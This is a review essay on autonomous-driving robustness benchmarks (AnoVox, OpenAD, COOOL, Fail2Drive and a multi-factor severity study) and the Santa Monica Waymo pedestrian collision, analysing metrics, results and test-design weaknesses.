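The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous cube gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. RbA reached 57.3% and REAL 43.3%, while guessing gives 50%. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous cubes, both methods would also flag essentially every normal cube. On earlier benchmarks, RbA's false alarm rate at the same detection rate was below 12%.

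REAL's performance collapsed when it was trained without unknown objects in the scans, and it gave a cow about the same anomaly score as the ground. Its original training scans contained such objects, although the training procedure ignored them when it corrected the network's errors. Bogdoll and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the method needs unknown objects in its training data, which would mean that earlier tests had overstated its performance.

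That explanation is plausible, but the scoring also affects the results, and it is AnoVox's main weakness. A cow 2 metres long, 1 metre wide and 1.5 metres tall fits into 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 cubes, and a small object can vanish because each cube has only one label. AnoVox reports higher scores on the original sensor data and warns against comparing the cube scores with earlier results. The comparison between sensors isn't quite fair either, because AnoVox uses the simulator's exact depth data to place RbA's scores in space. Placing them with depth estimated from the camera image did not work well enough to use.

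### Finding and naming strange objects

*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses real recordings and lacks this control over the training data. It contains 2,000 scenes selected from five driving datasets: Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo's. Every scene has camera and LiDAR data and at least one unusual object that the original annotators had not labeled.

A vision-language model selected candidate scenes, and people filtered them. People also drew or corrected two- and three-dimensional boxes around the objects. The model then labeled each object, with an accuracy of about 90%, and people checked the labels. The result is 6,597 unusual objects and 13,164 common ones, in 206 classes.

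The unusual objects in the OpenAD benchmark include open manholes, cement blocks and wires on the ground, as well as familiar things in odd forms, such as cars with open doors and motorcycles under rain covers. OpenAD also covers some known things in unexpected places, such as a bicycle on a car's rear rack. It labels each class as "seen" or "unseen" for each of the five datasets, so testers who know which dataset a detector was trained on can score the two groups separately.

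A three-dimensional detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre and its name is similar enough to the true name. The distance limits are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. To compare names, the tester uses CLIP's text encoder to turn them into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are, so "truck" and "lorry" can match. Recall is the share of true objects that a detector finds, averaged here over the four distance limits, with a strict similarity limit of 0.9 for the name.

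These are some of the results for detectors trained on nuScenes. OpenAD-G is one of the researchers' own methods. It takes boxes and names from GenerateU, a general image detector, and places them in three dimensions.

| Detector | Seen classes, nuScenes scenes | Unseen classes, nuScenes scenes | Seen classes, other datasets | Unseen classes, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer v2 (cameras) | 56.6% | 0.0% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
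| BEVFusion (cameras and LiDAR) | 59.9% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Find n' Propagate (LiDAR) | 18.5% | 10.8% | 23.4% | 7.5% |
| OpenAD-G (cameras and LiDAR) | 14.5% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 17.0% |
| OpenAD-G combined with BEVFusion | 64.8% | 10.6% | 39.1% | 16.9% |

BEVFormer v2 and BEVFusion are specialists that can output only the common class names they learned, so the scoring rules almost guarantee them zeros. These scores show that the specialists can't name unfamiliar objects, but not that they fail to detect them. If BEVFusion drew an accurate box around a cement block and called it a barrier, it would get no credit, even though the car could still steer round the block.

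Xia and colleagues argue that object names matter because a car has to determine whether it can hit an object safely and whether the object might move. Names do help with a plastic bag and a cement block, which call for different manoeuvres, but for many objects a coarse answer such as "solid and not moving" would be enough. OpenAD's main weakness as a test for driving is that it has no score for such answers, and a second set of results scored without the names would largely fix this.

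The results for familiar classes, such as cars and pedestrians, may matter more on the road. BEVFusion's recall for these classes fell from 59.9% on nuScenes scenes to 20.6% on scenes from the other datasets. The cities, countries and sensors all changed, so the cause of the drop is unclear. General models were less affected by the change of setting, but they also produced many useless detections, such as the sky or several parts of one object.

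Objects that OpenAD treats as unseen may still have appeared in the training data. "Unseen" refers to the labelled classes in a driving dataset, and nuScenes surely contains cars with open doors that nobody labelled as a separate class. GenerateU had also learned from other images before its test on OpenAD. The selection of scenes may be biased too, because people could reject a scene that the model had wrongly chosen but could not recover one it had missed. Xia and colleagues found that existing models have trouble identifying open manholes and fallen wires, so the benchmark may contain too few of the objects that are hardest to recognize.

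### Judging what is dangerous

A car also has to decide which of the objects around it are dangerous. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a set of more than 200 dashcam videos. The name stands for "Challenge of Out-of-Label", and an out-of-label hazard is one outside a detector's predefined classes. The hazards in the videos include kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians.

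University and high-school students, supervised by researchers, annotated COOOL by drawing a box around each object in every frame and recording what the driver did. There are over 100,000 vehicle annotations and 40,000 animal annotations, but each box is counted separately, so a kangaroo that appears in 100 frames counts 100 times. When the driver reacts, most videos show three potential hazards, and some show as many as 18. This makes COOOL a better test of choosing between objects than a picture of a single sofa.

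A system has to determine when the driver started to react, which objects are hazardous, and what they are called. The final score is the average of three accuracies. For choosing the hazards, the formula is:

accuracy = correct choices / the larger of (true hazards, chosen hazards)

If a kangaroo is the only hazard and a system chooses three objects including the kangaroo, its accuracy is 1/3, so guessing extra objects lowers the score. The same rule applies to names, and a description counts as correct if it contains the right word. For a kangaroo, "a road sign with a kangaroo on it" therefore gets full credit, while "a large brown animal" gets none.

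COOOL measures accuracy on the driver's reaction as the share of frames in which the system correctly reports whether the driver has reacted yet. Suppose a driver brakes for a kangaroo at frame 150 of 200. A system that always answers "not yet" scores 75%. If a system reports a reaction one second early because it already treats the kangaroo as dangerous, it is marked wrong on every frame in that second. The metric rewards agreement with the driver, even when an earlier response would have been safer.

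The researchers supply a simple baseline program. It infers that the driver has reacted when the boxes start to move more slowly, picks the box nearest the centre of the image as the hazard, and uses a captioning program to name it. The paper gives no scores for this program, so there is no published baseline to compare later results with. Picking the box nearest the centre can also miss a child who runs in from the side, because the child starts near the edge of the image.

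COOOL's main weakness is that the tester gives each system the boxes in advance, so the system never has to find the kangaroo. Finding it is the hardest step for a detector that has no label for kangaroos. COOOL also has no training set and no definition of normality. *2COOOL* (2025), from the organizers of a follow-up workshop, describes COOOL's hazards as events "never seen during training", which is almost certainly false for the cars and pedestrians among them.

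*Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds that the competition had no separate validation set of labelled videos for tuning methods. It describes the videos as relatively low in quality, whereas AlShami and colleagues call them high-definition.

AnoVox, OpenAD and COOOL are all open-loop tests, so the system being tested does not control the car. COOOL comes closest to measuring behaviour because it records what a human driver did. However, a collision on a public road shows how much can depend on the car's speed before a hazard appears.

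### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with no one in it struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the most detailed account, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran across the road in front of it, from behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban.

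Other accounts describe the Suburban differently. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, states that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's version draws on video from the school and the car, so it is probably more reliable, though still preliminary.

Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both impact speeds are Waymo's own figures. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

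If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the human starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later. Waymo is therefore mostly comparing reaction times, and appears to assume that the human would also have been travelling at 17 mph.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It is also examining how the system behaves in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limit. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before it.

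By Waymo's figures, a small difference in speed could have prevented the collision. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount:

starting speed² − impact speed² = 17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that started braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped just short of the child. This assumes she came into view at the same distance and relies on approximate speeds. Waymo could be right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but a careful person might still have avoided hitting her by driving more slowly.

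Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB says all aspects of the crash are still under investigation, and a later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's inquiry but gives no outcome. The report also says that NHTSA is reviewing Waymo's school-bus recall because most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished updating its cars. In one violation recorded in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, so a faster reaction would not have helped. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March 2026.

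The Santa Monica collision would be a poor test of how a car handles novelty, because Waymo's training data very likely include children, and a child crossing between queuing cars outside a school is not very surprising. It would mainly test reaction time and how a car drives when something blocks its view (occlusion). A tester could separate these by restaging the scene with changes. Without the Suburban, the car could detect the child early, so a collision would suggest a problem with prediction or planning. With the Suburban in place, the tester could vary how far away the car is when the child appears to measure reaction time.

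To test caution, the tester could leave the child out and record how fast the car passes the queue. A collision score would not measure this, because a car that passes at 25 mph and one that slows to 12 mph would both hit nobody and get the same score. Adding noise or blur to the camera image would not help much either, because the child is not visible while she is behind the Suburban, and the car has to choose its speed based on the school, the queue and the other children.

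A careful human slows down near a row of stopped cars without knowing whether a child is behind them. A network trained by imitation could learn to do the same only from drives in which the driver slows for the cars themselves. TransFuser++ learned from a rule-based driver that braked for pedestrians only once they were in view, and such training can teach a network to leave this caution out.

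## Testing with matched pairs of routes

A tester can find out which part of a scene made the car fail by restaging the scene with one change, such as the Santa Monica queue without the Suburban. Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, applies this method to a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The familiar route in each pair has either a standard CARLA situation or no special event. The changed route has the same road, start, goal and traffic settings, with one targeted difference. If a pedestrian crosses on the familiar route, a zebra might cross on the changed one.

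The researchers designed 17 new classes of change in four categories:

| Category | Changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Road works beside the road; road works in the opposite lane; a picture of a child or a red light on a bus stop or advertisement; objects that leave the lane passable; a crowd on the pavement | Drive on normally |
| Slowing | Animals crossing; partly covered stop signs; a car that brakes without brake lights; an ordinary car that takes the right of way; a pedestrian who steps out from behind an unfamiliar object | Slow down or stop |
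| Steering | Vehicles parked at odd angles; road works with parts removed or replaced; unfamiliar obstacles | Go round |
| Behaviour | A fully blocked road; a wall across the road; pedestrians walking in the lane; a pedestrian who crosses while the car is passing road works | Wait, follow slowly, or stop in mid-manoeuvre |

All the routes are in Town 13, a CARLA map of 100 square kilometres with housing, industry and countryside. The routes average 219 metres, which is enough for one situation, so it is usually clear what the car failed on. Short routes also avoid a problem that Bench2Drive (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports with long ones, where driving scores vary widely from run to run.

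### What a pair rules out

Orion, a driving model that combines six cameras with a language model, has a driving score of 77.8 on Bench2Drive and 51.2 on Fail2Drive's changed routes, a drop of 26.6 points. The targeted changes account for only 1.8 of those points, because Orion scores 53.0 on Fail2Drive's familiar routes. The other 24.8 points probably come from the different roads and mix of traffic. Without the score on familiar routes, someone might attribute the whole drop to the unfamiliar situations.

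SimLingo has the opposite pattern. It succeeded on 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, a fall of 24.3 percentage points. Gerstenecker and colleagues report the gap relative to the familiar score:

relative drop = (familiar − changed) / familiar = (79.3 − 55.0) / 79.3 = 30.6%

If none of the changes made a route easier, SimLingo would complete both routes in about 55 of 100 pairs, fail only the changed route in about 24, and fail both in about 21. A tester with only the changed routes would count about 45 failures and might attribute them all to unfamiliarity, even though SimLingo would also fail the original route in about 21 of those pairs.

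A drop in success rate can look different in relative terms than in percentage points. The success rate of TCP, an older network with one front camera, fell from 39.1% to 31.4%, while that of HiP-AD, a newer one with six cameras, fell from 70.7% to 56.7%. Both lost about a fifth of their successes, but HiP-AD lost 14 points and TCP fewer than 8. A statement that success "drops by 20%" could refer to either measure, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

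Both drives in a pair start under the same conditions, but they can still diverge. If the test car slows down for an unfamiliar object, the vehicles around it react, and the car may meet different traffic at the next junction. The researchers ran every route three times with different random seeds and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of these chance differences. Each pair also changes only one thing, so the test doesn't measure how a car copes with several changes at once.

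### Seven learned systems

All seven learned systems did worse on the changed routes. The table also gives the harmonic mean (HM) of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), which the researchers use to compare systems:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

| System | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative drop in success | Relative drop in HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
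| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object data | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |

The success rate fell by an average of 15 percentage points, a relative drop of 22.8%. Orion and TCP had the smallest drops in HM, but both had already failed about half or more of the familiar routes, so their small drops don't show that they handle changes well.

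Newer systems succeed more often on both familiar and changed routes, but the gap between the two is about as large as for older systems. The paper *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) lists success rates of 95.0% on familiar routes and 75.0% on changed ones for BridgeDrive, and 93.3% and 70.7% for TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++. Those are relative drops of 21% and 24%.

### Which changes hurt most

For a closer analysis, Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the four systems whose HM on familiar routes was above 70. This table gives their HM on the changed routes, with the relative change from the familiar routes in brackets:

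| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | 53.6% |
| Steering | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 33.6% |
| Slowing | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 7.2% |
| Ignoring | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 4.4% |

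The systems did well when they only had to keep driving as before, and badly when they had to do something that CARLA's training scenarios rarely or never demonstrate. This matters for the argument for image perturbations, because a system does well on a corruption test, as in the ignoring category, by not reacting. These systems were already good at that but still hit walls and pedestrians. Fail2Drive includes no corruption tests, so its results don't show whether corruption scores would have predicted performance in the other three categories.

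The order of the top two categories depends partly on the choice of familiar route. In three of the four behaviour classes, the familiar route has no special event, and a good system almost always completes it. In the steering classes, the familiar route already contains a parked vehicle or road works, and the systems often fail it. The four systems' HM on the changed routes averages about 39 for behaviour and 41 for steering, so they were nearly equally bad at both. The drop is larger for behaviour mainly because the systems scored higher on the familiar behaviour routes.

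The choice of familiar route also affects what the drop means. When a zebra replaces a pedestrian, the car has to brake in both cases, so any drop comes from the animal's unfamiliar appearance or movement. When hay bales block a road that was empty, the drop reflects both the unfamiliar objects and the need to stop. The systems' training data contained only obstacles that a car can pass, so the hay-bale route can't be compared with a familiar route where the road is fully blocked.

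Very weak systems can even appear to do better in unfamiliar conditions. UniAD's HM in the steering category rose by 84.2%, but only from about 7 to 13.

### Road works with a piece missing

The road-works class shows what the systems had learned to recognize. A standard CARLA construction site has a large warning sign and traffic cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed or replaced some of these but left the lane blocked, so the car still had to go around.

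Removing the main warning sign lowered TransFuser++'s HM from 33.15 to 0. Removing the cones but leaving the sign lowered PlanT 2.0's HM from 100 to 0. An HM of 0 usually means that no drive succeeded, though a car can still get a reasonable driving score. SimLingo was less affected by changes to the site, falling from 75.74 to 56.12.

The researchers conclude that the systems have learned associations such as "a warning sign means change lanes" and don't work out which parts of the road are free. PlanT 2.0's result strongly supports this, because the system had handled the complete site perfectly and the obstacle was still there. The TransFuser++ result is weaker evidence, since it failed most of the complete sites too. The researchers suggest that TransFuser++ relies on the pattern of LiDAR points that the standard site produces, because the performance of SimLingo, which has no LiDAR,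 fell much less. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

None of the four systems reliably avoided unfamiliar obstacles, even when the obstacles were large and clearly visible to the sensors. TransFuser++ had the highest HM at 22.78, and the other three scored between 11 and 12. Many of the obstacles come from the same collection as CARLA's standard objects, so the graphics style probably didn't cause the failures.

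The opposite error also occurs. When road works were to the right of the road and blocked nothing, PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre. It did the same for a mailbox on the centre line, where it usually encountered cones. Both manoeuvres risked a collision with other traffic. SimLingo often prepared to change lanes for the road works, but then drove on without doing so.

### Blocked roads and people in the lane

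On the fully blocked routes, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object, but its HM fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but still did not stop reliably.

The most extreme case is a wall across the road. On four of the five wall routes, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road, and on the fifth it is plain brick. The HM of all four systems fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo steered along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture.

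The systems did not generally stop when the way ahead was blocked, so the deceptive picture can't be the whole explanation for their failures. A score of 0 means that they failed at the brick wall as well. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images, so a photograph could not have misled it. TransFuser++ has LiDAR, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it.

Some changed routes have a small group of pedestrians walking along the lane in front of the car. A safe driver would slow down and follow, or overtake with plenty of room. Most of the systems drove too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo had a collision in 87% of these drives, and its HM fell from 98.50 to 19.68. It often slowed down, but the text it generates with its driving commands described a car or cyclist that was not there. It had apparently learned to follow vehicles, but not to follow whatever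 is in front of it.

That language may make the driving worse as well as record a mistake. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared SimLingo with and without generated language on Bench2Drive. The language improved its driving on 14.5% of routes and worsened it on 23.6%. They did not test pedestrians in the lane, so their results don't establish that the imaginary cyclist caused the collisions.

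### Animals and altered stop signs

The systems did much better when they only had to brake for something with an unfamiliar appearance. Gerstenecker and colleagues added 17 kinds of animal to CARLA and had them cross the road in place of pedestrians. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond to deer and zebras, which have long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. HiP-AD tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian and draw the box around its legs. A car can therefore brake correctly for a deer because it has mistaken the deer's legs for a person, so a test that used only deer would overestimate how well the car handles animals.

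On another set of routes, the researchers covered parts of stop signs with textures such as snow and stickers. This is the change in Fail2Drive that most resembles an image corruption, although it alters the sign itself. Three of the four systems were unaffected, but SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognized the signs and stopped, but too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction. A tester who looked only at the infraction count would conclude that SimLingo had missed the signs.

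The systems also relied on which type of vehicle usually breaks the rules. In standard CARLA scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the self-driving car's right of way at a junction. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions, even though the other vehicle's movement was just as easy to detect.

### Failures to perceive and failures to act

A low score on a changed route could mean that the system missed the object or that it detected the object and did the wrong thing. The researchers could sometimes tell which from the system's internal output. When an unfamiliar obstacle blocked the lane, TransFuser++'s LiDAR data clearly contained the obstacle, but the system drew no box around it, which is a failure of perception. The failure was in planning when the system detected a vehicle but still planned to drive towards it at full speed.

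A perception error can also lead to the correct action. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often detected a car parked at an odd angle as if it were at the usual angle in CARLA. According to the researchers, this mistake could help the systems get past the car, presumably because they treated it as a familiar obstacle.

PlanT 2.0 separates planning failures from perception failures most cleanly because it has no perception stage. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a small planning network that takes a list of objects as input. Researchers can move, add or remove an object and record how the planned path changes, which is much harder to do with raw images. In Fail2Drive, the simulator supplies a correct list, yet PlanT 2.0 had the largest overall drop of the seven systems, 25.0% in HM, and finished below TransFuser++ on the changed routes. Because the list was already correct,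 better cameras or detectors could not have fixed these failures.

This shows that perfect perception is not enough, but it doesn't show that perception is unimportant. *AutoAgent0* provides evidence for the other side. Its researchers left a driving model called SparseDriveV2 as it was and added other components around it one at a time. These are averages over the familiar and changed routes:

| Configuration | Success rate | Collisions per route |
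|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based check that rejects dangerous plans | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With a recovery planner as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with exact object data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check prevented most collisions, but the car could only respond by braking, so its success rate fell slightly. Better detection then raised the rate by 14 points. The recovery planner, which chooses manoeuvres such as reversing or passing on the left, added another 9.4 points, though some collisions returned when the car passed obstacles. Exact object data added a final 6.9 points, and the researchers conclude that perception is the main remaining bottleneck.

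The two results are consistent. PlanT 2.0 had accurate data on where everything was, but the data did not help because the model had never learned to stop at a blockage. Accurate data became more useful to SparseDriveV2 once it had rules and manoeuvres for blocked roads. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the researchers added the components, so the gains don't measure how much of the problem is due to perception in general.

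### Checking that a route can be solved

If every system fails a route, the route itself may be impossible, for example because obstacles leave no gap and never disappear. To rule this out, Gerstenecker and colleagues added rules for the new situations to PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's exact data. The extended driver succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the changed ones (286 of 300 attempts, over three runs of 100 routes).

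The expert's results also help interpret the comparison between hay bales and an empty road. If stopping at a blockage were difficult in itself, the expert's success should have fallen noticeably too. It barely fell, so most of the learned systems' drop must come from what they had or had not learned. However, the expert's results don't show that rule-based driving copes better with the unknown, because the researchers wrote its rules with these situations in mind.

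Success with exact data also doesn't guarantee that a car could succeed with cameras, because the expert may react to pedestrians who are still hidden from the cameras, as PDM-Lite originally did. Later results largely remove this doubt for Fail2Drive as a whole. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a set of driving skills and a small vision-language model to BridgeDrive, and the combined system succeeded on 94.0% of the changed routes using cameras, LiDAR and radar.

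The expert is part of a public toolbox for building new situations. A researcher can place objects on a CARLA road, run the expert to check that the route has a solution, and then test a learned system on it. The expert can also generate training drives for these situations.

### Simulated roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that CARLA is only partly realistic. They argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary but not sufficient first step, and they don't claim that their scores carry over to real roads.

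"Necessary" is too strong for driving systems in general. A car trained on real video might fail in CARLA because the graphics differ from its training video, yet stop for real hay bales. The argument is more convincing for systems trained in CARLA, as these were. If such a system can't stop for a wall in the simulator it was trained in, there is little reason to expect it to stop for a real one.

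Some of the rules are also artificial. A blockage that vanishes after 60 seconds rewards waiting, while a real driver might turn round or ask someone what has happened. Simulated time can hide slow computation. In *AutoAgent0*, the car's controller runs 20 times per simulated second, but Claude Opus 5, the language model that picks recovery manoeuvres, took a median of 4.7 seconds of real time to answer a request. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 65 metres in that time. That delay is acceptable for a car already waiting at a blockage but not for one approaching an animal.

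Some evidence suggests that the problems are not specific to CARLA's graphics. *AutoAgent0* also tested its system in NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic closed-loop benchmark. The system raised SparseDriveV2's success rate there from 48.8% to 63.6%, so the same kind of help worked in two quite different simulators. On real roads, Waymo's recalls involved cars that detected a hazard and then acted wrongly. Some Fail2Drive failures are similar, but that doesn't show that Fail2Drive scores predict such incidents.

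### A handful of routes per class

One hundred pairs across 17 classes is about six pairs per class. With three runs each, a class score comes from about 18 drives, and repeated runs of one route are not independent. SimLingo's 87% collision rate with pedestrians in the lane is consistent with 13 collisions in 15 drives. Its stop-sign infractions would fit a rise from 1 drive in 18 to 6 in 18. Results for a single variant, such as the construction site without its sign, must come from even fewer routes.

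Results also vary between runs. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, Ling and colleagues report a success rate for SimLingo of 67.27%, plus or minus 2.11 points. With only 100 routes, the variation is probably larger. SimLingo's overall fall of 24.3 points and the collapse of all four systems at the wall are far too large to be noise. But the difference between HiP-AD's relative drop of 19.8% and TransFuser++'s 22.2% could easily be due to chance, and results on a single class are not a sound basis for ranking systems.

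The researchers respond that anyone can use the toolbox to add routes to a class that looks interesting, and that no amount of testing can cover every rare situation. Both points are fair, but a future version with 20 or 30 pairs in the most revealing classes would let testers diagnose particular failures much more reliably.

### What counts as unseen

Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects, but allow pretraining on other material, including pictures from the web. A zebra in CARLA, like the llama, may therefore resemble photographs a system was trained on. Gerstenecker and colleagues reply that tracing all such material is impractical, that general knowledge of this kind is a legitimate part of a system, and that they included situations unlikely to appear in real driving data.

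"Unseen" in Fail2Drive means only that something is absent from the standard CARLA training scenarios, so pretraining may have made some of the objects familiar. This barely weakens most of the conclusions, because the measured gap would then probably be smaller than the gap for truly unfamiliar objects. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, also had one of the largest drops, so pretraining clearly did not solve the problem for it. The objection matters more for comparisons between systems. If one system loses less than another in the animal class, it may generalize better, or its pretraining data may have included more images of those animals.

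### After the test is published

A benchmark gradually stops being new after it is published. Gerstenecker and colleagues have put all 200 routes online, along with the new objects, the toolbox, a hub for sharing scenarios and a leaderboard to which anyone can submit results. This lets others check the work, but the ban on training then depends largely on trust.

*ROSE-Drive* shows how the benchmark can influence a system without anyone retraining a network. Huang and colleagues first developed their driving skills on Bench2Drive and other CARLA routes. They then used 68 of the 200 Fail2Drive routes for further development. AI coding agents analysed records of the drives and revised the program code for the skills, while the weights of the neural networks stayed the same. These are success rates averaged over familiar and changed routes:

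| Driving model | Alone | With skills, before Fail2Drive development | With skills, after Fail2Drive development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |

The middle column is better evidence of performance in unfamiliar situations, because the skills had not yet been adapted to Fail2Drive. It includes most of AutoMoT's improvement and about half of SimLingo's. The last column, like BridgeDrive's 94.0%, is good evidence that the routes can be solved, but it can't be compared with the April results as a measure of generalization.

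Whether this broke the rules is debatable. The rules forbid "training or fine-tuning" on the routes, and Huang and colleagues did not train or fine-tune their networks on them. But the rules also define the benchmark as strictly a held-out test set, and revising a program after it fails on some of the routes clearly uses information from them. The researchers deserve credit for reporting the earlier results and for keeping 132 routes out of development. On those routes, AutoMoT's success rate rose from 68.9% to 94.7%. However, a held-out route can belong to the same class as a development route, and a system revised after failing at a wall on one street has an advantage at a wall on another.

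Huang and colleagues also tested their system on Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes that they never used for development. The revisions made on Fail2Drive raised the driving score on Longest6 from 44 to 52 with AutoMoT and from 39 to 47 with SimLingo. So the revised skills were useful beyond the routes that prompted them. This is evidence of better driving in general, but it doesn't show that the system is ready for the next unfamiliar obstacle.

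Smaller adjustments can also leak information. *AutoAgent0* compared settings for its plan checker on 34 Fail2Drive routes. It also set aside 20 pairs for calibration when comparing its system with alternatives. The system's average success rate was 83.8% on the other 80 pairs and 83.4% on the full set, which suggests the calibration routes did not inflate the main result much.

Testers can reuse the pairing method with new routes. They can freeze a system, build new pairs with the toolbox, check them with the expert, and keep them private until the test is over. If the system does well on the published blocked roads but badly on new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably adapted to the benchmark.

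## Varying how many things change at once

Each changed route in Fail2Drive differs from its familiar partner in one way, but on real roads several things often change together. A car trained on country roads in summer may first reach a city on a rainy night. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured how driving networks cope as such changes add up. They describe an environment by five factors:

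| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Scene | Rural, urban |
| Season | Spring, summer, autumn, winter |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow |
| Time | Day, night |
| Agents | Cars, animals |

The severity of a test, k, is the number of factors on which it differs from the training environment (the Hamming distance between the two). Suppose a network is trained on rural roads in summer, in dry weather, by day and among cars. A test on urban roads in the rain, with everything else the same, differs in scene and weather, so k = 2.

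The levels give 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 environments. Starting from one of them, a tester can change the scene in one way, the season in three, the weather in two, and the time and the agents in one way each. That makes 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 environments at k = 1. For k = 2, the tester multiplies the numbers for each pair of factors, such as 3 × 2 = 6 for season and weather, and adds the ten products to get 24 environments. Doing the same with groups of three factors gives 34 environments at k = 3.

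The study tests only a few of these. Its simulator, VISTA, re-projects recorded drives, so it can't supply conditions that nobody filmed. For a network trained in the rural summer environment, the coverage is:

| k | Possible environments | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 7 |
| 3 | 34 | 3 |

The 16 environments, including the training environment, are eight combinations of scene, season, weather and time, each in one version with cars and one with animals. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same set, with about two hours of recorded driving, or roughly 15 minutes per combination.

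### How far performance falls

Mallak and Maalouf tested end-to-end driving networks, which they call policies. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which scans an image for local patterns. Another was a vision transformer (ViT), which splits the image into patches and relates them to each other. In other policies, a small ViT learned to drive using patch descriptions from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which are large models pretrained on huge collections of images. The pretrained models' weights stayed fixed while the ViT learned.

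Each policy drove 100 closed-loop episodes per environment. An episode lasts up to 200 simulator steps at 30 steps per second, or less than seven seconds, and conditions stay the same throughout. These are average success rates for policies trained in the rural summer environment:

| Policy | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
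| ViT | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| ViT with 16 video frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 17 ms |
| ViT on DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| ViT on CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| ViT on BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

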